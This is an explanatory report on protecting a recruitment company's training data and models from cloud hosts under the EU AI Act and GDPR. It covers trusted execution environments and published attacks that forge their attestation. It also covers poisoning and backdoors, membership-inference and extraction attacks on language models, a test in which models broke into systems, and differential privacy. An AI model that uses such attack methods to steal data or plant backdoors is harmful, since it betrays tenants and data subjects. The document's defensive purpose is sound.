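In June 2026, CISA gave US civilian agencies three calendar days to deal with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers use AI (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). An agency that cannot install a fix in time must disable the software or disconnect it from the internet. Agencies previously had 14 to 21 days in most cases to deal with flaws that attackers were already exploiting (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). The NCSC wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

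CISA's criteria do not suit hosts very well. They include whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw and whether they can automate the attack. The NVIDIA flaw would probably not have qualified for the three-day deadline, because CISA's assessment listed no exploitation and no way to automate an attack. But a host lets strangers run programs on its machines, so it should fix within hours any flaw that lets one tenant reach another.

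Doing this for every flaw is hard. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most AI hosts use, had more than a thousand fixes in a single month, or over 30 a day (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A host can keep up only if it installs most fixes automatically, on a few machines first and then on the rest, and can move its tenants' jobs while machines restart.

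Fast patching does not stop an attacker who discovers a new flaw, and the models in AISI's test did original security research to get through. In that case, controls on credentials, networks and keys matter most because they limit how much the intruder can reach from the first compromised machine.

The speed of these attacks also affects which measures are appropriate under Article 15(5). A provider whose host patches monthly and has no staff on duty at weekends would have trouble defending that choice once the high-risk rules apply. The provider should ask the host how long its last ten urgent fixes took and who responds to weekend alarms.

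## Can data be kept secret from the host itself?

When only the tenant holds the encryption key, the host cannot read the stored data, but ordinary programs cannot process data while it is encrypted. Amanna and Shinde (2025), in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare*, point out that a program must first decrypt the data in memory, where insiders with enough access can read it.

Special hardware can hide the data from most of the host's staff during training, though it often slows training modestly. It gives much weaker protection against someone who can open the machine, as the host can because it owns the hardware.

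### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator while the data is in use. Current versions usually protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. The host's hypervisor, which could otherwise read the memory of every virtual machine, can read only encrypted data. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. An older Intel design, SGX, protects a single program.

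Training also needs GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to them. Only the processor and the GPU are treated as trusted, not the cables and circuits between them, so the processor encrypts each batch of data before sending it and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. GPUs that work together also encrypt the data they send each other.

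The host can still stop the job at any time and see how much data goes in and out. It may also be able to see which parts of memory a program uses. AMD's *TDXRay*, a bulletin on research into Intel's TDX, describes software that traces these patterns. An observer might be able to infer parts of a CV from them, although they do not show its text directly. AMD considers such leaks outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

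### A training job, step by step

Suppose the recruitment company wants to fine-tune its model on a host's GPUs without letting the host read the 2 million applications. A job could run as follows:

1. The company lists the hashes of the operating system, training program and settings it approves, and the firmware versions it accepts for the processor and GPU. It gives this list to its key service, which runs outside the host's control.
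2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The hardware hashes the first software that loads, that software hashes the next piece, and so on. The result is called a measurement.
3. The key service sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing the measurement and that number, and the GPU provides a similar report.
4. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers, that the measurements match the company's list, and that the number is the one it sent. The number stops the host from reusing an old report.
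5. If everything matches, the key service sends the data keys over an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment.
6. The training program loads the encrypted applications, decrypts them inside, compares their root hash with the approved one, and starts training.
7. The finished model, its saved copies and the logs leave the environment encrypted with the company's key.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues built a system of this kind in *ENCLAVEX* (2026). Checking the virtual machine and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average with the checking service on the same machine. It would take slightly longer over a network, but the delay is negligible for a job that runs for hours.

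Attestation also protects the program that compares the root hash, which hashes alone don't do. That program is part of the measured software, so an administrator can't replace it with one that always reports a match.

The company still has to know who can log in to the virtual machine. Many hosts manage their customers' programs with software called Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its contents. In their design, the key service therefore releases keys only to the measured program, and the operating system blocks attempts to copy the program's memory.

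On a managed platform, the host also writes the training software. A correct measurement proves that the host's program is running unchanged, but that program might still send the applications elsewhere. The company would have to read the source code, or rely on an auditor who has read it, to rule this out.

### How much slower is it?

Measured slowdowns from confidential computing range from almost nothing to several times the normal running time. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested inference, which means running a finished model, on a machine rented from Google Cloud. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested both inference and training on a server with eight newer GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest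 in the technology.

| Measured by | Hardware | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference | 15% and 17.5% fewer tokens per second for two models |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Inference | 35% to 63% overhead, lowest with large batches |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Inference, tuned software | About 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, standard software | 34% to 39% fewer tokens per second |
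| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 11% to 13% longer, or 24% with a low-precision number format |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, with the encryption imitated in software | Training | 8.7 times as long on average |

Much of the slowdown in inference comes from software that was not written for this hardware. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One common program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The GPU's own calculations were hardly any slower.

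Training on several GPUs adds a cost that inference on one GPU does not have. Each GPU learns from different examples, so the GPUs have to combine their adjustments after every batch. Lee and colleagues count the encryption and decryption operations each GPU performs per batch as

4 × k × (n − 1)

where n is the number of GPUs and k is the number of exchanges. A small image model with five exchanges needs 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 142 exchanges and needs 1,704. Its training took almost 42 times as long as without protection. Sending fewer, larger bundles cut this to about three times.

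Those multiples are too high for current hardware. Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption between GPUs because NVIDIA had not released the necessary drivers, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured the actual encryption. But the explanation still holds, since Asad and Grunseid also attribute all of the training overhead to traffic between GPUs.

Moving data can also be a bottleneck. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, confidential mode reduced the copying speed from main memory to the GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. For inference, this matters mainly at the start, because the model stays on the GPU once it is loaded. Training on video or large images constantly needs new data, so the GPU may have to wait. Training across several machines is harder still, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect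 of this restriction.

The recruitment company would barely notice these slowdowns. Its 20 gigabytes of text would take about six seconds to copy even at the lower speed, and a ten-hour training job would take a little over 11 hours at 13% overhead. An employer with 10,000 applicants a month needs only one score about every four minutes.

### What can a tenant rent today?

According to Lee and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential virtual machines, and Microsoft also offers them with protected NVIDIA GPUs. Google's version, as Wang and colleagues describe it, combines Intel's TDX with a single H100, which is enough to fine-tune a small language model. A tenant that needs eight GPUs should ask whether the host can supply all of them in confidential mode, since a host may not offer it even if the hardware supports it.

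*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a ready-made Microsoft service that runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, so a customer can check the attestation against this list before sending any CVs.

A tenant should also check the settings of a machine sold as confidential. Wang and colleagues tested one such machine and found that Secure Boot, which blocks unauthorised software at startup, was off.

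AI companies may still have work to do. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve AI security, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. Some of the team work for firms that sell AI security services.

### Attacks by someone who can open the machine

Since late 2024, researchers have repeatedly broken these environments with cheap equipment. BadRAM, an attack published in December 2024, makes a memory module appear larger than it is, which lets an attacker overwrite a confidential virtual machine's memory on AMD processors. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, the attacker needs physical access to the machine or, in some cases, very deep control over its software. AMD released firmware updates, and SecurityWeek reports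 that the researchers confirmed the updates work.

Later attacks use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket. The interposer for one of these attacks, Battering RAM, costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers are based. On Intel machines, the attack let the researchers read and change data inside SGX. On AMD machines, it bypassed the BadRAM fix and could plant backdoors in a virtual machine, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix this weakness.

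WireTap, also from 2025, only reads memory traffic. The researchers used it to extract the keys that sign SGX attestation reports. They told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as genuine and read the data.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended this attack to newer servers, using equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to forge TDX reports. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so that a GPU job passed the check while running without protection. On AMD's latest processors, they recovered a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine.

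*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes the newest physical attack, which uses an interposer, a small board that someone can install in minutes. The board blocks some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. The attack affects both Intel and AMD machines, and on Intel TDX it also lets an attacker forge attestation. Earlier interposers for this type of memory slowed it down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed.

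*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way server processors encrypt memory. Encrypting the same data at the same address always produces the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier desktop chips did not have this weakness, but they could protect far less memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the problem in existing processors with an update.

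The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope and did not plan to add them to the public list of vulnerabilities, though it recommended a setting on some newer processors as additional protection against Battering RAM. Intel (2025) took the same position on TEE.fail, and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not release a fix. Sellers of the technology can be less careful in their claims. Amanna and Shinde of Google Cloud describe the protected data as inaccessible even to physical attacks.

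### Attacks through software alone

An administrator may also be able to break the protection remotely. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that gives a malicious host full access to the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and lets it forge attestation. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time.

*Mior* (2026) interferes with the processor's security checks at startup and can both expose and change data. *SKYFALL* recovers data left in the processor's fast internal memory. The Hacker News covered both attacks in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

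These attacks threaten the company more than an interposer does, because one administrator could use them remotely on many machines. The usual advice is to install fixes promptly and have the key service reject old firmware, but a host that can forge a report can also falsify the firmware version in it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

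Intel's TDX has its own problems, and one weakness affects attested connections more generally. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the customer has checked a genuine one. The flaw affected a system Meta uses for WhatsApp. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The company should therefore ask how the service that releases its keys ensures that the machine receiving them is the one it checked.

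### What protection remains when the host owns the building?

A trusted execution environment still protects well against some attackers. Another tenant who escapes from their virtual machine, or a thief with an ordinary administrator's password, can't read the memory of the company's applications without also exploiting a flaw in the hardware or its firmware.

*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are more resistant to physical attacks because someone has to install a device on the machine. But guards alone are not enough, because an attacker with the attestation key from a single processor outside the data centre could sign false reports about other machines. The company's key service should therefore release keys only to specific processors that the host has identified as its own. Intel notes that a machine's owner can identify it through its certificates, and Chuang and colleagues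 report that some services are already introducing location checks and lists of identified processors.

The list doesn't protect the company from the host itself, which draws up the list and can open every machine on it. To attack a tenant, the host's management would need a technician, some inexpensive equipment and control over the machine's software, and the tenant would probably never find out.

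This protection is still far better than none, because the host has to sabotage its own machines to read applications, and several employees may have to take part. Without it, an administrator can read them during routine maintenance and might do so by accident. A foreign government that orders the host to hand over data faces the same obstacle, though the law may determine whether it can also order the host to break the hardware.

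### Calculating with encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption avoids the need to trust the hardware. In a simple version, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b)

The company could use this for a bias test. For each of 10,000 applicants, it encrypts a 1 if the person belongs to a certain ethnic group and a 0 otherwise. The encryption uses random numbers to make every encrypted value look different, so the host cannot tell the ones from the zeros. The host multiplies the encrypted values of the 2,000 people who got an interview and returns the result. The company decrypts it and learns how many of the 2,000 belong to the group, for example 180. This works well, but the company could do the same sum on a laptop.

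Training a model also requires multiplying encrypted numbers by one another. Fully homomorphic schemes can do this, but each multiplication adds noise to the result, and the program must regularly run a slow operation to reduce the noise. According to Bicakci, the technique is still several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models. If it made training only 1,000 times slower, a ten-hour job would take almost 14 months.

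Secure multi-party computation splits each number into shares held by different hosts. To hide an exam grade of 7, the company could give 62 to one host and 45 to another. The shares add up to 107, and the last two digits are the grade. Each share on its own looks random. The hosts can add such numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and training needs an enormous number of multiplications. Bicakci reports overheads similar to those of homomorphic encryption, and communication that scales poorly with model size.

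The company would also have to pay at least two hosts and trust them not to combine their shares. Using two data centres that belong to the same host would not keep the data secret from that host. For now, both techniques suit totals, averages and small models, but not fine-tuning a language model.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data stay where they are and the model travels. Each employer would keep its own applications, train a copy of the model on them, and send the changed copy to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the copies, giving more weight to employers with more applications:

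new model = (n₁/N) × model₁ + (n₂/N) × model₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of applications the first employer holds, and N is the total. The coordinator sends the new model back, and the process repeats over many rounds. The coordinator could run on the host's machines without receiving any applications, although the models it receives may reveal something about the applicants.

The main burdens are equipment and data transfer. Every employer needs a suitable GPU and someone to maintain it. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If 50 employers each send and receive it 20 times, they transfer 32 terabytes. They could reduce this to 80 gigabytes by leaving the model unchanged and training only an add-on with 20 million parameters.

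Federated learning also gives attackers a new way to poison the model. An employer, or a thief who controls its machine, can send the coordinator any parameters without inventing applications. The attacker can also exaggerate the changes so they outweigh everyone else's, or overstate the number of applications. The company can't look for fake records because it never sees them.

The coordinator can limit the size of each change and examine those that differ from the rest, though some will differ for innocent reasons. Some methods reveal only the sum of all the changes, which protects applicants better but prevents the coordinator from comparing one employer's changes with another's.

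The company is still the provider under the Act, so Article 10 applies even to training data it can't inspect. It would have to give each employer a program that runs the quality checks locally, and get signed results back.

### The company's own machines

The simplest way to keep data from a host is to process them on the company's own equipment. Whether buying that equipment makes financial sense depends mainly on how much the company would use it. Suppose a machine costs €40,000 and a similar one rents for €4 an hour. The purchase pays for itself after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous use, not counting electricity and staff. A company that fine-tunes for only 100 hours a year would be better off financially if it rented.

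The bias-test data is different because the company can separate the heavy computation from the sensitive data. The host's GPUs score the test CVs, which have no field for ethnic origin. The company then downloads the scores and compares them with the applicants' ethnic origin on an office computer. The host never holds the sensitive data set, although it might still infer someone's background from a name or club membership in a CV.

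A company that owns its machine still faces risk from its own staff, and a small company may protect its office less well than a large host protects a data centre. If the company puts the machine in a rented room at a data centre, someone else still controls the building.

### What can the company claim?

A provider may want to write in its technical documentation that the host has no access to sensitive data. How far it can go depends on the method:

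| Method | Claim it can support | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Storage encrypted with the company's own key | The host cannot read the stored data | Data that the host's machines process |
| Trusted execution environment | The host's staff cannot read the data in normal operation | Physical attacks, hardware and firmware flaws, memory access patterns |
| Homomorphic encryption | The host calculates without being able to read the data | Anything the company sends unencrypted |
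| Multi-party computation | No single host can read the data | Hosts that combine their shares |
| Federated learning | The host does not receive the records | What the model's changes reveal |
| The company's own machines | The host has no access | Backups or support tools that use the host |

The company therefore should not claim without qualification that the host has "no access" to data in a trusted execution environment. It should name the processor and GPU, list the attacks it has considered, and keep the attestation reports with the rules its key service applied. These records are good evidence that the host did not read the data by ordinary means. For the bias-test set, where Article 4a forbids access by "other parties", the company can make a much simpler claim if it keeps the data on its own machine.

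Keeping poisoned data secret does not make them safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) explains that trusted computing can show which source a program got its data from, but not whether the data are correct. If a vendor's batch contains 250 poisoned applications, the training program will decrypt them inside the trusted environment and the model will still learn the backdoor. A genuine attestation report will confirm that the approved program was running.

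The host cannot scan records it cannot read, but the company can also run a scanner inside the environment. The company adds the scanner to its list of approved software and blocks all of the scanner's connections except the one that sends out an encrypted list of suspicious records.

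## What can leak through the trained model?

Even if the training data stay encrypted, someone who can only query the model can sometimes detect traces of the data in it. The risk is highest for models fine-tuned on a small data set and for records that occur several times. It is much lower for a record that a large model has processed only once during training.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This alone can do harm. If an employer learned that the recruitment company's training set contained an application from one of its staff, it would know this person had looked for another job. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce training text, such as an applicant's address. Reconstruction means working out a record, or a missing part of it, from the model's answers. The draft standard prEN 18282 counts all three as confidentiality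 attacks.

### Fine-tuned models

A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, and training raises the probabilities of the training text. But a high probability alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because a CV full of stock phrases is probable under any language model. Better attacks compare the text's probability under the model with its probability under a reference model trained without that text.

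Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use the base model from before fine-tuning as the reference. Their attack looks only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model guesses wrongly. Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the correct token at some of these places and lowers it at others. With P as the sum of the increases and N as the sum of the decreases, the score is

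EZ = P / N

If the increases add up to 12 and the decreases to 4, the score is 3. The higher the score, the more likely the text was in the training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, with three passes through the data, then tested whether an attack could tell 10,000 training texts from 10,000 others. When it wrongly flagged 1% of the other texts, the attack identified 66.3% of the training texts from Wikipedia and 82.6% of those from a collection of news articles. When it wrongly flagged 0.1%, it identified 14.0% and 33.1%, respectively.

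Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct hits. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 employees, of whom 10 are in the training set. At the Wikipedia rates for 1% false alarms, the employer would correctly identify about seven employees and wrongly suspect about ten.

The method of fine-tuning makes a large difference. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a small add-on. On the news articles, the attack caught the following shares at 1% false alarms:

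| Model | All parameters trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

If the recruitment company trains on its 2 million applications only once, each should leave a weaker trace than in these tests. An employer could not carry out this attack, because it requires the probability of every token and the company's system returns only a single score, but someone with a copy of the model file could.

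### Large models that see each record once

Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large models trained on their data only once. Some early successes came from flawed tests. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. A simple classifier without access to the language model used differences in the writing to identify 94.7% of the training texts, with a 5% false positive rate.

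*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fairer test. It used a copy of a model saved partway through training, and compared texts the model had already processed with texts that came later in training. The two groups were alike because the developers had shuffled the data. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks did significantly better than chance.

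An attack that uses more computation works to some extent. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Against models trained for one pass through the data, their attack ranked a random training text above a random unseen one just under 70% of the time at best, where chance would be 50%. For their largest model, with a billion parameters, the figure was 55%. In a separate test, training for ten passes instead of one raised the figure from 57% to 80%.

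In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the trace more directly. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. As a reference, they used the official model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack detected 3.8% of new documents inserted once, or 8.8% with a better scoring method. No real attacker would have such a close reference, but a reference model trained from the public recipe worked almost as well.

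These results are consistent with each other. Training on a document once leaves a trace in the model, but the trace is usually too faint to identify a single document, and attacks that use little compute miss it almost entirely.

Some records are much more exposed than the average. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of text, they identified 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers. CVs are also short and formulaic, so their exposure may be closer to that of the posts. Repetition also increases exposure. The attack identified 6% of papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each. If an applicant sent the same CV to eight of the company's employers, it could be in the training set eight times.

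Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. This could help a data vendor prove that someone used its data without permission, but only if the vendor has similar documents that certainly were not used. Training on some scientific papers raised the probability the model assigned to papers it had never processed, and this effect was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper. A vendor without matched documents might therefore accuse a company that never used its data.

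### Memorised text

In the usual extraction test, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes it, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A match does not always prove memorisation, since a capable model can repeat text from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore counts a text as extracted only if the model assigns it a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data could explain.

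Commercial models can reproduce very long passages. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to output 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, without having to bypass any safeguards (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Most of their experiments with other copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in part, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model would reproduce an application that appears there once.

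A record can be vulnerable to membership inference and still be very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these. A company that tests only for extraction could therefore miss a membership leak.

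### Reconstructing a missing detail

An attacker may know everything in an applicant's CV except her previous employer, and also know that she got an interview. They could submit the CV with each likely employer and see which version the model scores most confidently. If the model has memorised her record, that may be the version with the true employer. But the guess may also be right only because people with similar CVs often worked there. To measure the leak, the company should run the same test on applicants outside the training set and compare how often the guesses are right in each group.

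Rare records are at greater risk. CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from location, medical history and habits in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The training data contain few patients from some areas, and an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of these patients has cancer. In the recruitment data, applicants who trained abroad could be exposed in the same way.

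Recovering text from the vectors in a search index is a similar attack, but it targets the index instead of the model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits all of these attacks by making the trained model almost equally likely to come out the same with or without any one record. A training program M is differentially private if, for any data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

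Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr is the probability over the random choices made during training. M(D) is the model that results from training on D, and e is about 2.718. S can be any outcome that interests an attacker, such as all the models for which a membership test would flag Anna's application. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely her application can make that outcome, and δ (delta) is a small extra probability that ε does not cover.

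The formula limits membership inference. If a test flags Anna 1% of the time when she is not in the data, it can flag her at most e^ε × 1% of the time, plus δ, when she is. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7%, and with ε = 2 it is 7.4%. With ε = 5 it is 148%, which is no limit. The guarantee holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet and for attackers who have the model file.

δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A program that published each of the company's applications with a probability of one in 2 million would satisfy δ = 1/2,000,000, yet it would publish one application on average.

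### Private training, step by step

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The usual method, which they also used, works like this:

1. The program picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it computes the gradient, a list of the changes to the parameters that would make the model fit this record better.
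3. It measures the length of each gradient g, written ‖g‖, and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit C. In symbols, it multiplies g by min(1, C/‖g‖).
4. It adds up the shortened gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the batch size and adjusts the model.
5. An accounting program works out how much ε all the rounds use up together, so that training stays within the planned total.

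Shortening the gradients limits how far one record can move the model, and the noise hides what remains of its effect. Large batches keep the noise from also hiding what the records have in common. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences on average, and the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.614 × C. Across a billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 19,400 × C, which falls to about 4% of C when averaged over the batch. With batches of 5,000, it would be almost four times C, more than the largest possible signal. The recruitment company could reduce the problem by training only a LoRA add-on. With 20 million parameters, batches of 5,000 and the same noise setting, the noise would be about 0.55 × C.

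VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sinha and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of two models trained without privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
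| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The model trained with privacy protection does much worse than Gemma 3 on factual knowledge, but the gap is much smaller on social situations. Only part of the gap is due to privacy protection, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. The team detected no memorised text in the protected model when it tested about a million training samples, whereas every version of Gemma trained without this protection had memorised some.

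Private fine-tuning should reduce accuracy less than private training from scratch, because the base model has already been trained on the language. It protects the applicants in the fine-tuning data but not the people in the base model's training data.

The company should also count everything from one applicant as a single record. If it counted each application separately, the privacy guarantee would be weaker for someone who applied eight times. VaultGemma's guarantee, for example, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated copies count as separate sequences.

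### Does differential privacy stop poisoning?

A limit on the influence of each record also limits what a poisoned record can do. But the limit weakens quickly as the attacker adds more. For k records, the factor e^ε becomes

e^(k × ε)

and the allowance δ grows too. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7 for one poisoned record and 148 for five. Suppose there is a 1% chance that clean training would happen to produce a model that favours the attacker's phrase. With five poisoned records, the formula already allows that chance to rise to 100%. For 250 records the factor is about 10¹⁰⁸, so the guarantee is worthless against the attacks that Souly and colleagues tested.

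To keep the factor at 2.7 for 250 records, the company would need ε = 0.004, which is 500 times stricter than VaultGemma's. That would probably require too much noise for the model to be useful. Shortening gradients and adding noise may still weaken a backdoor in practice, but the company would have to test whether they do.

### What can the host add?

If the host runs the interface to the model, it can withhold token probabilities and limit and log queries. Query limits help mainly against extraction, which can take many attempts. They do little to protect any one applicant, because the attack by Ilić and colleagues runs each text through the target model only once. An employer allowed 1,000 queries a day could test 1,000 employees a day if the interface returned token probabilities. Logs might reveal such testing, for example if an account submitted CVs for jobs that were not open.

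Access control on the model files matters more, since a thief with a copy can run unlimited queries that nobody logs. The host should protect the copies saved during training just as strictly. Banaei and colleagues found that a document's trace is strongest soon after the model trains on it and then fades, so an earlier copy may reveal more about some applicants than the finished model does.

Only the provider can reduce what the model learns about individuals. The recruitment company can remove names and addresses, merge repeated applications, make fewer passes through the data, and use LoRA or private training. On a managed platform, private training is possible only if the host's software supports it. The company can also return rounded scores. It should run the published attacks on its own model before selling it.

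Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that hiding a model's training data from its users conflicts with making the model useful. They recommend either leaving private data out or letting only authorised people see the outputs of a model fine-tuned on it. Under the second option, the recruitment company would have to fine-tune a separate model for each employer, because employers have no right to see one another's applications.

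### When is the model itself personal data?

If the model counts as personal data, the company has to protect the stored file under the GDPR, as it does the applications. The main guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board. According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities must decide case by case. A model designed to give out personal data from its training set is never anonymous. For any other model, two likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the data:

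- that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

The assessment covers all means that the company or anyone else, including people who should not have access, is reasonably likely to use. The company must therefore consider what a thief could do with the model file, even if the interface is well guarded. Authorities may expect less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for a public one. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks included in that test.

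Because the standard applies to each person, a low average success rate for attacks is not enough to show that a model is anonymous. If an attack identifies 4% of ordinary applicants but 79% of those who applied eight times, whether the model is anonymous depends on the 79%. The opinion names differential privacy as a useful technique but sets no value for ε. A model fine-tuned on 2 million full applications has several of CNIL's warning signs, including personal data in fine-tuning, rare records and possible duplicates. The company should treat the model as personal data unless thorough tests show otherwise.

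CNIL distinguishes the model from the system built around it. If users cannot access or copy the model, and attacks through the system fail to extract personal data, using the system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model itself is covered. An employer that sees only scores might then not be processing past applicants' data, but the company and its host would still have to protect the model file.

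The EDPB's newer draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, was open for comment until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*). It follows a judgment of the EU Court of Justice under which the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). A host might therefore argue that a model is anonymous in its hands because the host has no realistic way to identify anyone. This argument will probably fail if the host stores the model for the company. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, treats the customer's point of view as the one that counts when one organisation processes data for another.

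The law may still change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU is negotiating a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR, and that the member states want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data.

A company that wrongly classified its model as anonymous may find out when someone extracts an applicant's details. CNIL expects the company to stop further extraction and investigate whether anyone has already exploited the weakness. If a data breach puts people at risk, the company must notify the authority within 72 hours, and must also tell the applicants if the risk is high. In serious cases, CNIL may order the company to retrain or withdraw the model.

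## What must the host do by law, and what must the contract settle?

Under the AI Act, a host that only rents out machines has almost no duties. The Act affects it mainly through its contract with the AI provider. Other EU laws bind hosts directly and cover several things that Articles 10 and 15 leave out, including data theft.

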